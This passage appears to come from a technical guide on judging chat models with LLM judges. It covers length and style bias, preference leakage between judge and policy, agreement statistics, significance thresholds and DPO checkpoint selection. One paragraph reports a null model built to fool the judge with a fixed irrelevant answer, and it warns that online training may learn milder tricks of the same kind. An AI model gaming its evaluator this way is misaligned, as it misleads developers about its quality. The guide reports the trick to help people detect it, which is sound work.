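Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction therefore removes most, but not all, of the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

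Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, taking two from each of 250 topics. The judge writes its own answer first, then rates the model's answer against one from GPT-4-0314 on a five-point scale. It rates every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model turns these into a win rate, with clear losses counting more than narrow ones, and repeated resampling of the verdicts gives a margin of error.

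A style-controlled score adds answer length, headings, bold text and lists as variables in the Bradley–Terry model. When the team asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its ordinary score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but its style-controlled score fell from 41.7 to 39.8.

The choice of fixed opponent also matters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 models and found that rankings agreed best with human rankings when the opponent was middling in strength. Against a very weak opponent, two good policies both win almost every time, which makes them hard to tell apart.

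### Why length and style sway a judge

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so length can predict human preference until developers start training for it. Any judge can also see length and formatting, but only one that knows the subject can spot a factual error.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's Arena-Hard answers to measure how style and factual errors affect the score. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Extreme compression may make an answer less useful, but a small penalty for false statements is harder to justify.

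Human votes have a similar bias. When LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Human comparisons therefore also need to control for style.

### When the judge and the training signal share preferences

If the judge shares biases with the model that supplied the training labels, the policy can learn those biases and score well without being better. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then used both source models as judges. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a policy's win rate under the judge that supplied its training data exceeds its average win rate under the two judges.

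The score was 23.6% when the policies imitated the source models' answers and 5.2% when they were trained with DPO on the source models' verdicts. For a policy that averages 50%, 5.2% means a win rate of 52.6% with one judge and 47.4% with the other. This 5.2-point gap is more than twice the largest gain from the exploration bonuses and samplers described earlier.

Choosing another model from the same family doesn't solve the problem. In the imitation experiment, newer and older relatives of the source models still gave leakage scores of 8.9% and 2.8%. Reward models also slightly favour text from their own base model's family, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). Hiding which model wrote an answer helps little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doing so changed judges' self-preference by only about 8%.

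Newer judges also favor models from their own family. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude Opus 4.8 judge with a GPT-5.5 judge. The Claude judge was more lenient overall, and it gave Claude agents a further 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

The best precaution is to choose the policy, reward model and judge from different model families. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used Qwen, Gemma and Gemini for these roles, although Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

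### Gaming the benchmarks and agreeing with people

A model can score highly without answering the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a fake model that always gives the same irrelevant response, designed to fool the judge. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact trick, but an online run that uses a similar judge as its reward has thousands of chances to produce milder ones.

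The benchmarks matched human rankings well when they came out. Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, where 1 means an identical order. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared benchmark scores for 23 later models with a human ranking from April 2025, and found correlations of only 0.75 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Among the ten highest-ranked of those models, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.34. Correlations usually shrink when the models are closer in quality, but two versions of the same policy are likely to be closer still, so the benchmarks may rank them even less reliably.

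Agreement on single answers is also easy to overstate. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge matched the majority of human raters on 72% of argument pairs, while two people agreed only 56% of the time. This 16-point gap exaggerates the judge's advantage over a person, because a majority is less noisy than one rater. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 56% agreement would mean that a typical person sides with the majority 67% of the time, so the judge's lead would be about 5 points. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling the votes of raters who disagree often makes judges look as good as people.

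Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because judges share errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study, three judges agreed with one another more than the human experts agreed among themselves, but the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the experts' average (0.16 to 0.33). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a vote among eight judges was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

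A developer can check a judge on the task at hand using the method in *DSArena* (2026), which collected verdicts from three recent models on 500 comparisons with human votes. It measured agreement on single pairs and on the overall ranking separately.

### How large a difference has to be

With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} = 0.0176$$

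or about 1.8 points. The difference between two separately measured scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, 2.5 points. At the usual 95% level, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 5 points. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the threshold is about 6.

A paired comparison can detect smaller differences. Suppose the offline run beats the fixed opponent on 400 prompts (49.7%) and the online run does so on 430 (53.4%). As separate scores, they are too close to distinguish. But suppose the verdicts on the two runs differ on only 150 prompts, with the online run alone winning on 90 and the offline run alone on 60. The standard error of the difference is then

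$$\frac{\sqrt{90 + 60 - 30^2/805}}{805} = 0.015$$

With the runs paired by prompt, the lead of 3.7 points is about 2.5 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Pairing helps because prompts that are easy or hard for both runs no longer add noise. The judge can also compare the two runs' answers directly, in which case the better run needs to win on about 53.5% of the 805 prompts for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

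These calculations leave out variation between random seeds, so one run per method isn't enough. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the sampling of prompts adds a standard error of 1.5 points to the difference between two methods. The total standard error is then 2.6 points with one run per method and 1.9 with three. With only one run per method, adding prompts could never bring it below 2.1.

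The judge also adds some noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran the same Gemini judge ten times at a temperature of zero, and about 5% of its verdicts changed between runs. This noise mostly averaged out over a whole benchmark. Changing the judge had a larger effect. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, the Gemini judge reproduced 12 in every run, but only 8 held for every judge. Adding a second judge from another model family is therefore more informative than repeating the first many times.

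### When a lower loss means a lower win rate

Developers can't avoid these measurements by choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show this with three possible responses to one prompt. Raters prefer the best to the middle one 90% of the time, and the middle one to the worst 60% of the time. Each training pair contains one response from the policy and one from the starting model, so the data are fully online. With $\beta = 1$, two possible policies compare as follows:

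| | Best | Middle | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate over the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Policy P | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 51% |
| Policy Q | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% |

(The paper prints different losses and win rates for P and Q, but its probabilities give these, and the conclusion is the same.)

P has the lower loss, but Q has a much higher win rate because it has shifted to the best response. Q has also made the middle response much less likely relative to the worst one, and DPO penalises this wrong ranking heavily. Pairs of those two responses account for 0.33 of Q's loss, but the mistake has little effect on the win rate because raters barely distinguish the two.

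In another of Zhang and Ranganath's examples, the policy with the lower loss has both a lower win rate and a larger KL divergence from the starting policy, so drift doesn't explain the mismatch between loss and win rate. They advise choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

### Warning signs

- *Longer answers.* The raw win rate rises much faster than the length-controlled one. Compare answers of similar length before accepting the gain.
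- *Lost skills.* Chat scores rise while mathematics, factual accuracy or instruction following gets worse, as happened to mathematics in the chat-only runs by Lanchantin and colleagues. Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only at 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers.
- *Falling diversity.* Repeated samples for the same prompt become nearly identical. Later rounds then have fewer differences to learn from.
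- *Reward rising while human preference does not.* Return to the last checkpoint that people preferred, and collect new comparisons before continuing.
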